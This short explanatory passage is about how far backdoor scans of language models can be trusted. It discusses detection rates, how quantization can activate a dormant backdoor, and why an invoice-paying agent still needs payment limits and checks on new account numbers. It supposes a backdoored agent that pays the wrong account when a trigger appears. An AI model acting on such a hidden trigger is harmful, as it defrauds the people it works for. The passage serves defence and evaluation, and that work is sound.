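This reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor whose detection rate someone has measured. If the detector catches just 10% of backdoors that respond to a date or a tool's output, a clean scan lowers the odds of such a backdoor by only 9%. A clean scan provides no reassurance about attacks that the detector can't detect at all.

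The team also has to scan the model file that the invoice agent will run, because quantization can activate a backdoor that is inactive at full precision. If the scanner finds no working trigger in that file, the team can report that result and add that the scanner caught 41 of 47 models with either of two planted backdoors in its published test. The result makes a backdoor similar to those two less likely. It is not evidence that the agent will pay the right account when an invoice contains another kind of trigger, so the team still needs payment limits and checks on new account numbers.
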